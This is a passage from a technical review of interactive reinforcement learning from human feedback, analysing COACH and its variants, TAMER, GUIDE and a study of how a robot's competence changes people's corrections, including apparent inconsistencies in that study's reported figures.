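A wrong baseline can also do harm without an eligibility trace. On the robot, MacGlashan and colleagues used a variant of the update that changes the action preferences directly instead of following the slopes of the policy. In its simplest form, a response f to an action changes the preference for that action by α × f and leaves the others alone. With exact advantages, the average change is the same as under the original update. But suppose a trainer's responses are all 2 points too high for the learner that takes the worst action nine times in ten. She responds to that action with 1.3 instead of −0.7, and its preference rises by an average of 1.17α, compared with 0.57α for the best action, so the learner gets worse at first. The rule with the convergence proof does not depend on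 the trainer's baseline in this way.

### What the convergence claim requires

The proof covers the basic update, without the delay or the traces. If the average feedback for action a in state s is Q(s,a) − v(s) under the learner's current policy, the average update follows the gradient of expected reward. The learner then converges to a local optimum, where no small change to the policy would increase expected reward, though a very different policy might. Proofs of this kind also place conditions on the step sizes and the noise.

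MacGlashan and colleagues concede that a trainer can only estimate the learner's policy by watching. If she misjudges how often the learner takes each action in the state she is judging, only her baseline is wrong, and the error cancels because it is the same for every action. Misjudging what the learner will do afterwards makes her Q-values wrong too, and that error may differ between actions.

Suppose again that the right turn in the hall leads to a doorway. While the robot kept bumping into the doorway, the right turn was worth 1 and the left turn 2. Now the robot can get through and the right turn is worth 5, but the trainer hasn't noticed. She still rates the right turn a point below the left, so COACH will train the robot to prefer the left. The robot may then use the doorway so rarely that she has little chance to find out she is wrong.

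The virtual dog experiment can't show whether people meet the condition on average, because it tested only one action, and COACH depends on how people rate different actions relative to each other after the same history. So the steady dog's −18.3, which the advantage model doesn't easily explain, isn't necessarily a problem for the basic update. If trainers were 18 points too harsh on every action, the harshness would cancel out.

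### The missing discount factor

Shah and colleagues wanted a rule that would work with whichever kind of feedback a trainer chose. They considered advantages, rewards for single steps, and right/wrong feedback, where the trainer gives 1 if the action matches her target policy and 0 if it doesn't. They object that COACH leaves out the discount factor. The policy gradient theorem weights a visit at step t by γ^t, but COACH weights updates at steps 0 and 10 equally.

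To illustrate what can go wrong when a learner ignores discounting, they use five states in a row. The learner starts in the middle. On the left it passes through a state with a reward of 4 and then one with a reward of 10. On the right it finds the 10 first and then 0. The two directions are worth

Left: 4 + 10γ

Right: 10 + 0γ = 10

Left and right are worth the same when γ is 0.6. When γ is 0.5, left is worth 9 and right is worth 10, so the learner should go right. A learner that ignores discounting compares 14 with 10 and goes left.

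The example is less damaging to COACH than Shah and colleagues suggest. With step-by-step rewards, COACH's trace shrinks the credit for later feedback, so going left earns 4 + 10λ. COACH therefore behaves as if γ were 1, as they say it does, only if the trace doesn't fade, and a designer who set λ to 0.5 would get the right answer. Shah and colleagues are right that λ can't fully replace γ, because it discounts later rewards without reducing the weight of states that the learner reaches late. But their example doesn't show this, since its only choice comes at the first step.

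Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, isolate the missing weight and give an example in which omitting it is disastrous. The learner has one parameter for all states, so its probability of choosing each of two actions is the same in every state. Always taking the first action gives rewards of 1, −2 and 100, while always taking the second gives −1, 2 and −100. The discount factor is 0, so only the first reward should count, and the first action is better. It is also better without discounting, by 99 to −99.

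With a discount factor of 0, each choice gets credit only for the reward that follows immediately. The first state pushes the learner towards the first action, and the second state pushes it twice as hard towards the second action. The theorem would give the second state a weight of 0, but an update that leaves out the weight counts both states fully. The learner then ends up always taking the second action, which is the worst policy with or without discounting. No action gets credit for the reward of 100, because it arrives whatever the learner does in the state just before it.

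This result also matters for advantage feedback. Shah and colleagues say in their abstract that COACH can fall short under all three kinds of feedback, but in the paper they exempt advantages, citing MacGlashan and colleagues' convergence argument. That argument assumes that the learner visits states according to the discounted d(s), and a robot that runs each episode from start to end does not. Nota and Thomas's example works just as well with advantages as with Q-values. So if γ is below 1, the abstract seems more accurate than the exemption.

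The failure can happen only when states share parameters. If each state has its own parameters, leaving out γ^t makes the learner adapt faster than it should in states it reaches late, but each update still goes in the right direction. Nota and Thomas note that sharing is normal for learners that use neural networks or can't observe the full state. Both conditions usually hold for a robot that sees through a camera.

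Leaving out this weight is also common. Nota and Thomas checked eight widely used policy gradient algorithms and found that none included it explicitly, and only one of the eight papers mentioned leaving it out. They add that such methods have worked well in practice, for reasons nobody has fully explained. The objection applies only if someone wants to discount. A person who wants a robot to reach its dock probably cares about the tenth metre almost as much as the first, and with γ at 1 the missing weight is 1 at every step, so leaving it out changes nothing.

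### E-COACH, the episodic variant

Shah and colleagues' alternative, E-COACH, counts the steps since the start of the episode and multiplies each response by γ^t. The trace doesn't fade, so λ is effectively 1:

e ← e + ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

θ ← θ + α × γ^t × f × e

The single factor γ^t does two jobs. Suppose the trainer gives a reward at step 7, and the trace passes it back to a decision at step 3. Its weight is

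γ^7 = γ^3 × γ^4

γ^4 discounts a reward received four steps after the decision, and γ^3 is the theorem's weight for a state the learner reaches at step 3. In the five-state example with γ = 0.5, going left earns 4 + 5 = 9 and going right earns 10, so E-COACH goes right.

For step-by-step rewards, Shah and colleagues prove that the average update follows the policy gradient, so E-COACH moves towards a local optimum (or possibly stalls at a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some change would still help). For advantages, later feedback cancels out, as it does in COACH, and the same result follows. But because the trace never fades, E-COACH is fully vulnerable to the trainer whose generous feedback rewards the longer route. Discounting reduces this problem somewhat, since her later responses count for less.

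The proof for right/wrong feedback is weaker. It assumes that E-COACH gets close to the best policy for the feedback, when the earlier proof promises only a local optimum. It also takes the best possible total to be one point per step for ever, which is what the target policy earns if the episode never ends. In many tasks the episode ends at the goal. Put the delivery robot three metres from its dock again, with 1 point for each metre towards the dock, 0 for each metre back and a γ of 0.9. Driving straight in earns

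1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

and shuttling forward and back for ever earns

1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.66 + … = 5.26

so a learner that maximises the discounted total should never dock. A designer could avoid this by continuing to give 1 point per step after the robot has docked, or by using a γ below about 0.618. (Above that, a robot one metre from the dock earns more by backing up and returning for ever than by docking.) The basic COACH update, without a trace, has no such problem if each state has its own parameters. It doesn't add up later feedback, so the 1 for each correct move simply makes that move more likely.

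E-COACH also depends on short episodes. With a γ of 0.99, a response at step 300 has a weight of about 0.05. A robot that makes a decision every 33 milliseconds reaches step 300 in ten seconds. After a minute, the trainer's feedback would have almost no effect until someone started a new episode.

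## Tests of COACH in simulation and on robots

The convergence proof for COACH describes average updates, so its designers also tested COACH in a simulated grid and then on a robot. It did well in both tests, but a program gave the feedback in the grid and a co-author gave it to the robot.

### Three algorithms and three kinds of feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues enlarged the grid from their dog experiment to eight cells by five. The learner starts in one corner and has to reach the far end of the same row. It gains 5 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for entering any of the six cells in between, so the best route goes up a row, along it and back down, in nine steps.

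They compared COACH with TAMER and with Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Sophie used. Each algorithm learned from three kinds of feedback. Task feedback was just the points above. Action feedback added 1 point for every move that matched an optimal policy. Improvement feedback was the exact advantage of each move under the learner's current policy.

They ran each of the nine combinations 99 times, stopped any episode that reached 1,000 steps, and plotted the median number of steps to the goal:

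| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Best | Can fail to learn | Poor without a trace |
| Action | Poor | Best, by a little | Good |
| Improvement | Poor for most of the training; 14% of runs still did badly after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

COACH did badly with task feedback because it had no eligibility trace (λ was 0), so the 5 points at the goal affected only the last move. In a further run with λ at 0.9, it learned reasonable behaviour, though more slowly than Q-learning. The paper doesn't report how COACH does with that λ under the other two kinds of feedback, so it is unclear whether one setting would suit all three.

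Q-learning failed with action feedback because of a positive reward cycle. With a discount factor of 0.99, stepping forward and back forever is worth about 50 points, while taking the best route to the goal is worth about 12.

With improvement feedback, TAMER's median run caught up with COACH's after about ten episodes. But 29 per cent of the TAMER runs hit the time limit in all 100 episodes. The median doesn't show this, because it can be good even when 49 of the 99 runs fail.

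The program computed improvement feedback with the same formula that COACH assumes. It used the learner's exact action probabilities, responded to every move immediately, and didn't respond less as training went on. So the simulation shows what would happen if trainers gave advantages as feedback, but it can't show whether human trainers do.

### A TAMER that adds without subtracting

The version of TAMER in this comparison also has a problem. The original TAMER subtracts its current prediction from each response before updating, but the rule that MacGlashan and colleagues print for the grid simply adds 0.2 times the response to the old value. The value is therefore a running total of past feedback and no longer predicts the next response. This rule is the simplest form of the update in the COACH variant that they used on their robot.

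This hardly matters with action feedback, because most wrong moves earn 0 and their totals never grow, but it can matter a lot with advantages. For example, a state might have three actions worth 0, 8 and 10, and the learner might currently favour the one worth 8. Like the TAMER in the grid, it chooses at random one time in five, so it takes that action about 87 per cent of the time and each of the others about 7 per cent. V is then 7.6, so the action worth 8 has an advantage of 0.4 and the action worth 10 has an advantage of 2.4.

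Over 100 visits, the printed rule adds

0.2 × 0.4 × 87 ≈ 7

to the total for the middle action, and

0.2 × 2.4 × 7 ≈ 3

to the total for the best one. The learner keeps choosing the middle action, and its lead grows. The original rule would bring the prediction for the middle action to 0.4 and leave it there. The first time the learner tried the best action, the prediction for that would rise from 0 to 0.48, and the learner would switch.

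The printed rule fails here because frequent actions get more updates, which COACH corrects for by dividing by the action's probability. A similar effect could produce runs that never reach the goal. In the starting corner, driving into the wall loses no points, while an occasional random step into the first penalised cell loses one. Driving into the wall is therefore slightly better than average, and its total could slowly increase for as long as the learner stays there.

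If the researchers ran the rule as printed, the 29 per cent failure rate is little evidence about TAMER's assumption that feedback comes from a fixed function, since this version doesn't estimate such a function. But the subtraction may have been left out only when the rule was written up, in which case the failure rate does apply to TAMER.

### Why Q-learning coped in another grid

Shah and colleagues simulated E-COACH, an episodic variant of COACH, so their experiment doesn't test the original. They ran each algorithm ten times for 150 episodes on a 10 by 10 grid and plotted the average reward. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback, including advantages. TAMER had difficulty with advantages, even though the TAMER rule printed in their paper subtracts the current prediction.

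The success of Q-learning is surprising at first, because it treats feedback as reward and adds it up. But exact advantages have a convenient property when they are added up. In a grid where every move has a certain outcome,

A(s,a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a route to the goal has two steps, with rewards of 0 and 5 and no discounting, and that V is 3 at the start and 4 in the middle. The advantages are

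0 + 4 − 3 = 1

5 + 0 − 4 = 1

which add up to 2. That is the route's total reward, 5, minus the value of the starting state, 3. The value of the middle state cancels, and the same happens on any route, however long. Every route from the start therefore gets its ordinary score minus the same 3 points, so a learner that maximises total advantage ranks the routes correctly. It can't gain by going in circles either. Stepping to the middle and back earns 1 and then 0 + 3 − 4 = −1.

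This works perfectly only while V stays the same. As the learner improves, V changes, so the learner's stored estimates mix feedback from different baselines. Shah and colleagues conjecture that gradually lowering the learning rate would let V and the estimates settle together, but they leave the proof to future work.

The Q-learner in the 8 by 5 grid was also handicapped because it always took the action with the highest estimate and chose at random only to break ties. If it fell into a loop, each move was what its policy always did, so the advantage was 0 and the simulated trainer gave it no reason to stop. With the published settings, the estimates in a two-cell loop shrink by only 0.2 per cent per visit and never fall below an untried action's starting value of 0. That would explain much of the floundering. Shah and colleagues do not say how their Q-learner explored, but occasional random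 moves would have broken such loops. They also do not mention a row of penalised cells next to the start.

Some of the disagreement may come from the number of runs and how they were summarized. If 14 per cent of Q-learning runs also failed in the larger grid, a set of ten runs would have no failures about 22 per cent of the time. For TAMER, a failure rate of 29 per cent would mean about three failed runs in ten, which would lower the average but have little effect on the median. Shah and colleagues remark that TAMER did well with advantages in the 2017 paper. This is true of its median run after the first ten episodes, but not of the 29 per cent of runs that failed.

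Q-learning is still not a safe choice for human trainers, because the feedback around a loop cancels only if the trainer gives exact advantages. If the trainer gives half a point too much feedback for every move, the two-step loop yields a gain of 1 each time round instead of 0.

### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose to go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The trainer gave feedback of +1, +4 or −1 with a Nintendo Wii controller, which could also pause the training.

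The robot learned from features the researchers built, not from raw images. The features recorded roughly where a pink ball and the orange top of a cylinder appeared in the camera image, and how much of the image each one filled, which gave a rough idea of distance. Each action's preference was a weighted sum of these features plus a term that did not depend on the image. The trainer couldn't see the features, so she could not tell exactly which situations the robot would treat as similar.

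Three of the five behaviours needed only direct praise and blame:

- In push–pull, the robot approached the ball when it was far away and backed off when it was near.
- In hide, it backed away from a near ball and turned away from a distant one.
- In ball following, it drove to the ball.

The other two behaviours combined simpler ones. To make the robot alternate between the ball and the cylinder, the trainer first taught it to drive to the ball and turn away once it got close, then taught it to do the same with the cylinder. When both objects were present, turning away from one brought the other into view, so the robot went back and forth.

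For cylinder navigation, the trainer used lure training, in which an animal learns to follow an object and is then led with it through a harder task. The robot learned to follow the ball, and she used the ball to lead it to the cylinder. She then gave a single feedback signal of +4, which strengthened everything the robot had just done, including turning to face the cylinder, approaching it and stopping. After that, the robot drove to the cylinder without the ball.

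COACH learned all five behaviours with the same settings. Each took less than two minutes, or about 3,600 decisions, including the trainer's checks that it worked. TAMER used the same image features and learned the first three behaviours, but neither of the combined ones. It tended to forget, so the trainer had to repeat old lessons after each new one. After the cylinder lessons, it had lost part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course on the way back.

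MacGlashan and colleagues attribute the forgetting to how TAMER treats each response as a target, the fault they isolated with the pink ball. TAMER failed with the lure for a different reason. Its credit window covered only actions from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds before a response, so no button press could reward a manoeuvre that took several seconds. COACH had a second, very long trace for this purpose. The long trace is an advantage on a robot, but it is unrelated to whether people judge actions against the current policy.

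The paper describes these results as qualitative and provides a description and a video, but no number of attempts or success rates. The trainer was a co-author who knew how both algorithms worked and deliberately tapered praise and scaled it to the improvement, as animal trainers do. A trainer unfamiliar with diminishing returns might praise the robot just as warmly after it had learned. With a trace, steady praise can reward the robot for taking longer, as with the generous trainer in the previous section. The study shows that COACH can learn quickly on real hardware from noisy images when an expert gives the kind of feedback the algorithm assumes.

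### Deep COACH in Minecraft

For Deep COACH, Arumugam and colleagues replaced the hand-built features with a neural network and the robot with an agent in the video game *Minecraft*. The agent receives an 84-by-84-pixel image and chooses between going forward, turning left and turning right.

A few dozen clicks are far too few to teach a network to process images, so the researchers trained the first part of the network beforehand, without human feedback. They collected 10,000 images from an agent that moved at random, and trained a network to compress each image to 100 numbers and reconstruct it from them. They then froze the part that compressed the images. Human feedback changed only two small layers on top, with at most 30 units each, and the output layer that produced action probabilities.

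The agent always took its most probable action, although the theory requires it to choose at random according to its probabilities. The researchers accepted this because random choices make an agent's behaviour hard to read, and a trainer who can't tell what the agent is trying to do can't judge it. They also added a term to the update that keeps the three probabilities close together. A few responses are then enough to make a different action the most probable, so the trainer can see that her feedback had an effect.

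In the first task, the agent started at a random place in a room and had to reach a gold block in the centre within 200 steps. In the second, it had to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. Rewarding visits to corners would teach this patrol poorly, because a reward-maximising agent would stay in one corner and collect the reward repeatedly.

Deep COACH learned both tasks in 10 to 15 minutes, from fewer than 100 responses. Deep TAMER did as well at finding the block, so that task doesn't show which way of interpreting feedback is better. On the patrol task, Deep TAMER kept stopping, and in some runs it lost the behaviour it had learned and did not recover. The original COACH, with a linear policy over the same compressed images, failed to generalise in the first task and moved irregularly in the second. Sometimes its policy gave one action such a high probability that further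 feedback could not change it.

Two of the authors were the trainers for five runs of the first task and three of the second. They slowed *Minecraft* to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react, and tuned the settings informally. They say they were not claiming that most users would succeed.

They also gave less feedback as training went on, so Arumugam and colleagues call the feedback policy-dependent. This is the same kind of weak evidence as with Cobot. Most of the early feedback punished wrong moves, so it would have decreased anyway as the agent made fewer of them.

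### Replaying feedback meant for an older policy

Deep COACH needs so few responses because it uses each one many times. When the trainer responds, it stores a window of up to ten of the most recent steps, together with her response. At every later step, it draws 16 of these windows at random and learns from them again. The buffer of windows has no size limit, so in a patrol run of 500 steps with 100 responses, it replays the average response at least 80 times.

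Many of those replays happen after the policy has changed. As the first section described, Deep COACH multiplies each update by the ratio of an action's current probability to its saved one. In principle, this ratio does more than it seems to. If the agent took an action one time in twenty when the trainer responded, and now takes it nine times in ten, the stored response gets a weight of

0.9 / 0.05 = 18

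This weighting makes a batch of old responses count as if the current policy had produced it. If the responses all contain the same old baseline, the baseline cancels on average, as it does for a trainer who hasn't noticed that the robot has improved. The old responses are noisier because a single one can count 18 times, but they still change the policy in the right direction as long as the actions' Q-values have stayed the same.

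The argument requires the agent to have chosen its actions at random, and Deep COACH doesn't. At any given time its stored responses cover mostly the action that was then on top, so each action arrives with a different baseline. Suppose the trainer in the hall praised ten left turns in the morning, when turning left was an improvement. In the afternoon she praised five right turns and then stopped, satisfied. Say each turn had a probability of 0.4 when she praised it, and the policy now gives 0.3 to the left, 0.5 to the right and 0.2 to going straight. The weighted praise is

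Left: 10 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 7.5

Right: 5 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 6.25

If we ignore the trace and the term that keeps the probabilities close, replaying these 15 responses raises the robot's preference for the left turn and slightly lowers its preference for the right. The robot drifts back towards the long route even though nobody has praised that route since the morning. Arumugam and colleagues saw lapses late in the patrol task, when the agent cut through the middle of the room after a few updates from the buffer. It usually corrected itself after a few more updates. They attribute the lapses to ordinary forgetting, but out-of-date praise could produce similar behaviour, and they did not test for it.

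One alternative is to keep only recent feedback. D-COACH, a different algorithm despite its name, learns from advice such as "more" or "less" by turning each piece into a target slightly away from what the robot did. If a robot turns its wheel by 0.2 and is told "more", the target might be 0.3. If the right amount is 0.5 and the robot has since reached 0.45, replaying that target pulls it back. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) describes this problem and notes that D-COACH keeps a small buffer to limit it, which makes it learn less efficiently and overfit to recent behaviour. A successor, BD-COACH, stores the advice differently, by learning to predict what the person would say about a given action in a given state. "More" is still the right advice for a turn of 0.2, even after the robot's steering has improved. But this works only if the advice depends on the action and not on how the robot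 usually steers.

Another option is to let people revise their feedback. In *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), people scored whole attempts from 0 to 10, and the system kept every score. While someone scores a new attempt, the screen shows four earlier ones with their scores, which the person can revise. The system then learns from comparisons between attempts, with more confidence in a comparison when the scores are further apart. This protects against small random errors but not against rising standards. If a clumsy early attempt got an 8 and a better late one gets a 5, the formula treats the early one as better with 98 per cent confidence. Only revising the scores can fix this, and the person has to notice the problem. In the test with people, at most four users trained a simulated arm to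 press a button, using about 300 scores.

Ji and Chen's system, Pref-GUIDE, avoids comparing old feedback with new by comparing only scores given within the same five-second window. It gets 45 comparisons from the ten scores in each window and ignores differences below 5 per cent of the scale. When they removed the limit and compared scores from the whole session, the agents did worse. This is better evidence that people's standards shift than Ji and Chen's plots of scattered scores, because if the scatter came only from inattention, scores given far apart would be as comparable as those given close together. But the test does not distinguish between shifts that happen because the agent improves and shifts that happen because people tire or get used to the scale.

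### Fifty trainers from outside the laboratory

Ji and Chen used scores from an earlier experiment by Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024), reported in *GUIDE*. Zhang and colleagues point out that most studies of real-time human feedback had fewer than ten trainers, often including the designers, as the robot and *Minecraft* tests of COACH did. They recruited 50 adults with no knowledge of the algorithms or the tasks, and told them only to assess how well the agent was doing. People moved a mouse pointer up and down a scale instead of clicking, so the agent got a score at every step.

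The three tasks were a version of *Bowling*, a search for treasure in a maze, and a game of hide-and-seek. After ten minutes of feedback, the agents succeeded in the two maze games at a rate up to 30 percentage points higher than agents that learned by trial and error alone. They also did much better than agents that learned from human feedback with a version of Deep TAMER that the researchers had adapted for continuous actions. In *Bowling* the methods were nearly equal. Zhang and colleagues did not include COACH in the comparison, and neither did Ji and Chen a year later.

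After the trainers had left, Pref-GUIDE trained the agents for up to 50 more minutes with reward models fitted to the stored scores. Using one model per trainer beat the original method in every task for the 15 trainers who had done best in a set of cognitive tests, but fell slightly behind it in the treasure hunt when all 50 trainers were included. Letting the 50 models vote on each comparison gave the best results in every task, and in both maze games it beat a reward designed by experts. Voting helps against careless individuals, but it would not remove a habit that all 50 shared, such as scoring an agent leniently early in training.

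While a person is giving feedback, GUIDE treats each score as a reward and adds it to the points from the game. Treating feedback as reward produced positive reward cycles in the 8 by 5 grid, yet it worked for 50 untrained people, perhaps because of the design of the maze games. A trainer's score for one step is at most 1, and the game takes away 1 point per step. If the system adds the two without rescaling them, an agent gains nothing by wandering in circles, even with full praise, while finding the treasure brings 10 points.

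## How a robot's competence changes the corrections people give it

In most of the training sessions described so far, the learner improved as people trained it, so their feedback could also have changed because they were getting tired or more practised. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping each robot's competence fixed throughout the session. People stepped in earlier to correct a robot that usually succeeded than one that usually failed, and they more often corrected it when it was about to succeed. A third result, about failures that people did not correct, depends on figures that contradict each other.

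### A weak robot and a strong one

The 60 participants, recruited from a university community, each supervised a robot arm as it put shapes into holes of the matching colour. The arm attempted 64 placements, 16 for each of four kinds of shape. Participants could take hold of the arm at any time and guide it somewhere else. When they let go, it carried on to the nearest hole.

Half of the participants had a weak robot, which planned to succeed in 25 per cent of its placements, and half had a strong one, which planned to succeed in 75 per cent. When either robot planned to fail, it was equally likely to head for a hole of the wrong colour or a spot on the board close to the right hole. The researchers knew the plan, so they could tell what would have happened if nobody had touched the arm. A missed correction is a planned failure that the person did not correct, and an unnecessary correction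 is one made when the robot would have succeeded by itself.

They also varied how easy the motion was to read. "Predictable" motion took a short, efficient path. "Legible" motion exaggerated the path so observers could tell early which hole the arm was heading for, and "illegible" motion started towards holes other than its target. Combining these three types of motion with two levels of competence gave six groups of ten people.

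The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded more often. The robot actually followed a script, and everyone received the full bonus. The deception gave people a reason to correct the robot carefully while its policy stayed the same. People in the virtual dog experiment were told how good their learner was, but the published procedure for this study includes no such step. Participants saw one success and one failure in a tutorial, and otherwise had to judge the robot's competence by watching it.

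### When people stepped in

With legible and predictable motion, people corrected the strong robot earlier:

| Motion | Robot | Time before the correction | Path still to travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible | Weak | 14.8 seconds | 4.4% |
| Legible | Strong | 13.6 seconds | 16.1% |
| Predictable | Weak | 14.3 seconds | 4.6% |
| Predictable | Strong | 13.5 seconds | 14.2% |

Wang and colleagues also estimated how strongly the arm's motion up to that point suggested a goal other than the right hole. By this measure, too, people stepped in over smaller deviations when the robot was strong. The researchers report no such difference when the motion was illegible, perhaps because people could not tell a deviation from the arm's usual detours.

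The statistical tests treat all 1,950 corrections as independent, although only 60 people made them, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. The two groups also made different mixtures of corrections, a problem they do not discuss. About a quarter of the corrections to the strong robot were unnecessary, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the weak robot. An unnecessary correction has to come before the shape is in the hole, and usually comes when the arm is heading roughly the right way. A group that makes many of them will therefore seem to step in early and over small deviations, even if it responds to real failures in the same way as the other group.

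This could explain a lot of the difference. Suppose people corrected real failures when 4.4 per cent of the path was left, whichever robot they had. For the strong robot's average to be 16.1 per cent, unnecessary corrections would then have to come about halfway along the path. That is possible, since the timing of corrections varied twice as much for the strong robot with legible motion as for the weak one. Comparing only the placements where the robot was going to fail would show whether people tolerated larger errors from the weak robot.

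The unnecessary corrections are better evidence that feedback depended on the policy. People corrected 9.8 per cent of the strong robot's planned successes and 2.0 per cent of the weak robot's (p = 0.017). They were nearly five times as likely to correct a successful motion if it came from the robot that usually succeeded, even though both robots used the same planner and had the same task. This test used one rate per person, which avoids treating corrections as independent. But the rates for the strong robot varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, so a few people probably made many of the unnecessary corrections.

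### Two results that cannot both be right

Wang and colleagues report that people missed 11.3 per cent of the weak robot's planned failures and 2.8 per cent of the strong robot's (p < 0.0001). Of the placements people did not correct, 4.1 per cent of the weak robot's and 7.1 per cent of the strong robot's were failures. Wang and colleagues conclude from this second result that silence is a less reliable sign of approval when the robot is highly competent.

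The second result should follow from the other rates. In 100 placements, the strong robot plans 25 failures and 75 successes, so people leave uncorrected

25 × 0.028 = 0.7 failures

75 × (1 − 0.098) = 67.6 successes

and the proportion of failures is 0.7 / 68.3, or about 1 per cent. The weak robot plans 75 failures and 25 successes, so people leave uncorrected

75 × 0.113 = 8.5 failures

25 × (1 − 0.020) = 24.5 successes

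and the proportion is 8.5 / 33, or about 26 per cent. The reported figures are far from both of these, and they put the robots in the opposite order.

Wang and colleagues averaged each person's rates instead of pooling all the placements, but that can't explain a figure of 4.1 per cent for the weak robot. If people missed 11.3 per cent of its 48 planned failures, they missed 5.4 each on average. Nobody had more than 64 uncorrected placements, so the average proportion of uncorrected placements that were missed failures must be at least 5.4 / 64, or about 8 per cent, however the misses were spread across people.

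The number of corrections suggests that the paper mistakenly gives the weak robot's rate of uncorrected failures as the strong robot's. An appendix lists 1,411 corrections for the weak robot, out of 1,920 placements. That leaves 509 uncorrected placements, of which about 470 must have been successes if people corrected only 2 per cent of successful placements. At most about 39 failures therefore went uncorrected, which is 2.7 per cent of the 1,440 failures that the weak robot planned. The paper gives almost exactly this rate for the strong robot.

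So the labels for the two robots may have been swapped in both results. Another possibility is that the two measures were swapped, so that the figures for missed failures are really the proportions of failures among uncorrected placements, and the other way round. The table compares these possibilities, with the weak robot first in each pair:

| | Planned failures missed | Failures among uncorrected placements, as reported | The same, as calculated | Corrections, as calculated |
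|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 11.3%, 2.8% | 4.1%, 7.1% | 26%, 1.0% | 1,287 and 608 |
| Robots swapped | 2.8%, 11.3% | 7.1%, 4.1% | 7.9%, 4.0% | 1,409 and 567 |
| Measures swapped | 4.1%, 7.1% | 11.3%, 2.8% | 11.2%, 2.6% | 1,391 and 588 |

The appendix reports 1,411 and 539 corrections. Either swap makes the figures roughly consistent, though swapping the robots fits the counts slightly better. Both swaps also fit the appendix's figures for the second half of the session.

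Either swap would reverse the finding about missed corrections, because people would have missed more of the strong robot's failures than the weak robot's. If the robots were swapped, this difference persisted in the second half of the session, when people missed 8.2 per cent of the strong robot's failures and 0.8 per cent of the weak robot's. If the measures were swapped, the difference had disappeared by then.

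The finding about unnecessary corrections does not have this problem. The strong robot planned 480 failures but received 539 corrections, so at least 59 corrections were unnecessary. Even this minimum is 4.1 per cent of its planned successes, twice the rate reported for the weak robot.

These figures all come from the preprint, and the conference version may differ. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) summarises the earlier study as finding that people intervene earlier, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot appears more competent. It does not mention missed corrections. It also gives the study's data as 120 participants and 3,585 corrections, about twice as many as the 2025 paper reports. Counting the missed failures again in that larger set would show which version is right.

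### How much silence is worth

The advice to be more wary of silence when a robot is competent depends on the 7.1 and 4.1 per cent figures. Under all three calculations in the table, the weak robot's uncorrected placements were more likely to be failures than the strong robot's, mostly because the weak robot failed so often. If people missed 5 per cent of failures for both robots and never made an unnecessary correction, 13 per cent of the weak robot's uncorrected placements would be failures, compared with 1.6 per cent of the strong robot's.

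A learning algorithm may already know how often the robot succeeds, though, and then it needs to know how much the silence adds. The odds that a placement was a success should be multiplied by

P(silence | success) / P(silence | failure)

If the labels for the robots were swapped, silence from the person would be 0.902 / 0.113, or about 8, times as likely after a success as after a failure for the strong robot, raising its odds of success from 3:1 to 24:1. For the weak robot, the ratio would be 0.98 / 0.028, or 35, raising the odds from 1:3 to nearly 12:1. The strong robot's uncorrected placements would still be more likely to be successes, but each silence would be weaker evidence of success.

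Wang and colleagues' advice would therefore be right in a narrower sense than they intended. An algorithm that already takes the robot's success rate into account should give less weight to silence when the robot is strong. This also holds if the measures were swapped, in which case the ratios are 13 for the strong robot and 24 for the weak one. But if people really did miss 2.8 per cent of the strong robot's failures and 11.3 per cent of the weak robot's, the ratios are 32 for the strong robot and 9 for the weak one, and the advice is wrong even in this narrower sense.

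Missed corrections do more harm than unnecessary ones. Wang and colleagues point out that a person who corrects a robot unnecessarily still usually guides it to the right place, so the robot gets a good example. If she misses a failure, a robot that treats silence as approval will learn to repeat the failure. If the robot improves over time, its estimates of how often people miss failures and how often they correct successes may both go out of date.

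### Trust, expectations and effort

Wang and colleagues report the opposite of what they predicted. They had expected people to trust the strong robot more, and so correct it later and miss more of its failures. They had also expected people to distrust the weak robot and correct it unnecessarily.

The premise about trust is reasonable, since people in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) trusted a robot more when it performed well. It would also make sense for them to act on that trust when deciding whether to correct a robot. Suppose that, partway through a placement, the arm moves in a way that is twice as common in failed attempts as in successful ones. For the strong robot, the probability of failure rises from 25 to 40 per cent. For the weak robot, it rises from 75 to 86 per cent. Someone who steps in whenever failure is more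 likely than success would correct the weak robot and leave the strong one alone.

People seemed to do the reverse, Wang and colleagues suggest, because they came to expect a lot of the strong robot and intervened at any sign that it might fall short, but gave the weak robot the benefit of the doubt and waited until it was clearly about to fail. In support, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Paepcke and Takayama in which people who had been led to expect less of a robot were less disappointed by it and judged it more favourably.

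This explanation is close to the idea that people judge by advantage. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, the baseline is 0.75 for the strong robot and 0.25 for the weak one. A motion with an even chance of success is then 0.25 below the strong robot's baseline and 0.25 above the weak robot's. The person would be disappointed to see it from the strong robot and pleasantly surprised to see it from the weak one. But the study had only two levels of competence, so it cannot show whether people made a comparison this precise.

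If people missed more of the strong robot's failures, high expectations can't be the whole explanation. Trust may have made people watch the strong robot less closely, so they overlooked some of its failures, while high expectations may have made them react too quickly when they did notice something. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire at the end, but the paper does not report the scores or whether people who trusted the robot more also corrected it later.

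Another, simpler explanation for the late corrections is that they save the supervisor effort. She has to correct the weak robot about 48 times in an hour. The arm will carry the shape to the board anyway, so it is easiest to wait and then move the shape the last few centimetres. By then she can also see where the shape is going, so she rarely makes an unnecessary correction. With the strong robot, she has only about 16 failures to correct and less reason to save effort. If this explanation is right, her standards might be the same for both robots.

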